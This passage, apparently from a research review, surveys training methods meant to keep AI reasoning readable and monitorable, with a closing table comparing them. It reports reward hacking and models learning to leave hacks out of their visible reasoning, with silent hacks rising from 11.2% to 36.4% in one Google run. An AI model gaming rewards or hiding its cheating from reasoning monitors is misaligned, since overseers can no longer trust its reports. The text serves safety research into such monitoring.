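The gains may also be partly illusory. The researchers measured attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens, and found that monitorability rose with attention to the prompt and tended to fall as attention from the answer to the reasoning increased. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model could score well by discussing the prompt more fully, even if its answer didn't depend on that discussion. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". As a check, they changed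 the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed too. The results agreed well with the monitorability scores for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one, so the concern applies more to the smaller model.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

A seemingly simpler method, showing the reasoning to a grader and rewarding what the grader likes, has had mixed results. A small penalty for unfaithful reasoning worked well in UK AISI's experiment with exploitable coding tests. But Anwar and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reward models directly for helping a monitor judge correctly brought limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives a model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

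Scoring a model's reasoning can also teach it what to leave out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward process could see the reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task, became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

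If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by about a tenth. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was declining. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the scoring caused the change. However, there was only one small run of each kind.

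Mutual-information training also puts pressure on the reasoning, but in a different direction. A model that stops mentioning a hack loses reward if the omission makes its output harder to predict from the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders is a sensible precaution, but supervising only the output can still affect the reasoning. Researchers have proposed limiting this spillover by using separate models for the reasoning and the reply, or by applying the reward for the reply only to the reply's tokens.

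| Intervention | What it rewards | Measured benefit | Cost | How it could produce readable but empty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on filtered readable examples | Wording like that of the examples | DeepSeek describes more readable text but gives no rate | A drop in R1's mathematics score, which later training reversed | The model learns the style of an explanation without using its content |
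| Prover-verifier games | Correct solutions that convince a small verifier | People with little time judge correct solutions better | Fewer right answers than training for correctness alone | The model finds the answer another way, then writes a solution that is easy to check |
| Markovian training | Reasoning that predicts the answer without the question | Three other models could use the reasoning | 3.6 points of accuracy on average, and 13 on MMLU | The model states an answer it already had, with decorative steps |
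| Mutual-information training | Reasoning that distinguishes its own output from others for the same prompt | A monitor caught 37.4% of cheating programs, up from 1.4% | Longer reasoning in some cases, such as a fifth of the token savings after a length penalty | The reasoning predicts the output but leaves out what caused it |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on varied tasks | Correct answers and format | Monitorability score up by 0.15 in the first 300 steps | No extra reward needed, but gains depend on the data and can reverse | The model discusses the prompt more fully, but its answer doesn't depend on the discussion |
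| Scoring the reasoning directly | Whatever the grader prefers | Almost completely faithful reasoning in UK AISI's experiment | Silent hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks in the run by Google | The model leaves out what the grader penalises and keeps the rest |
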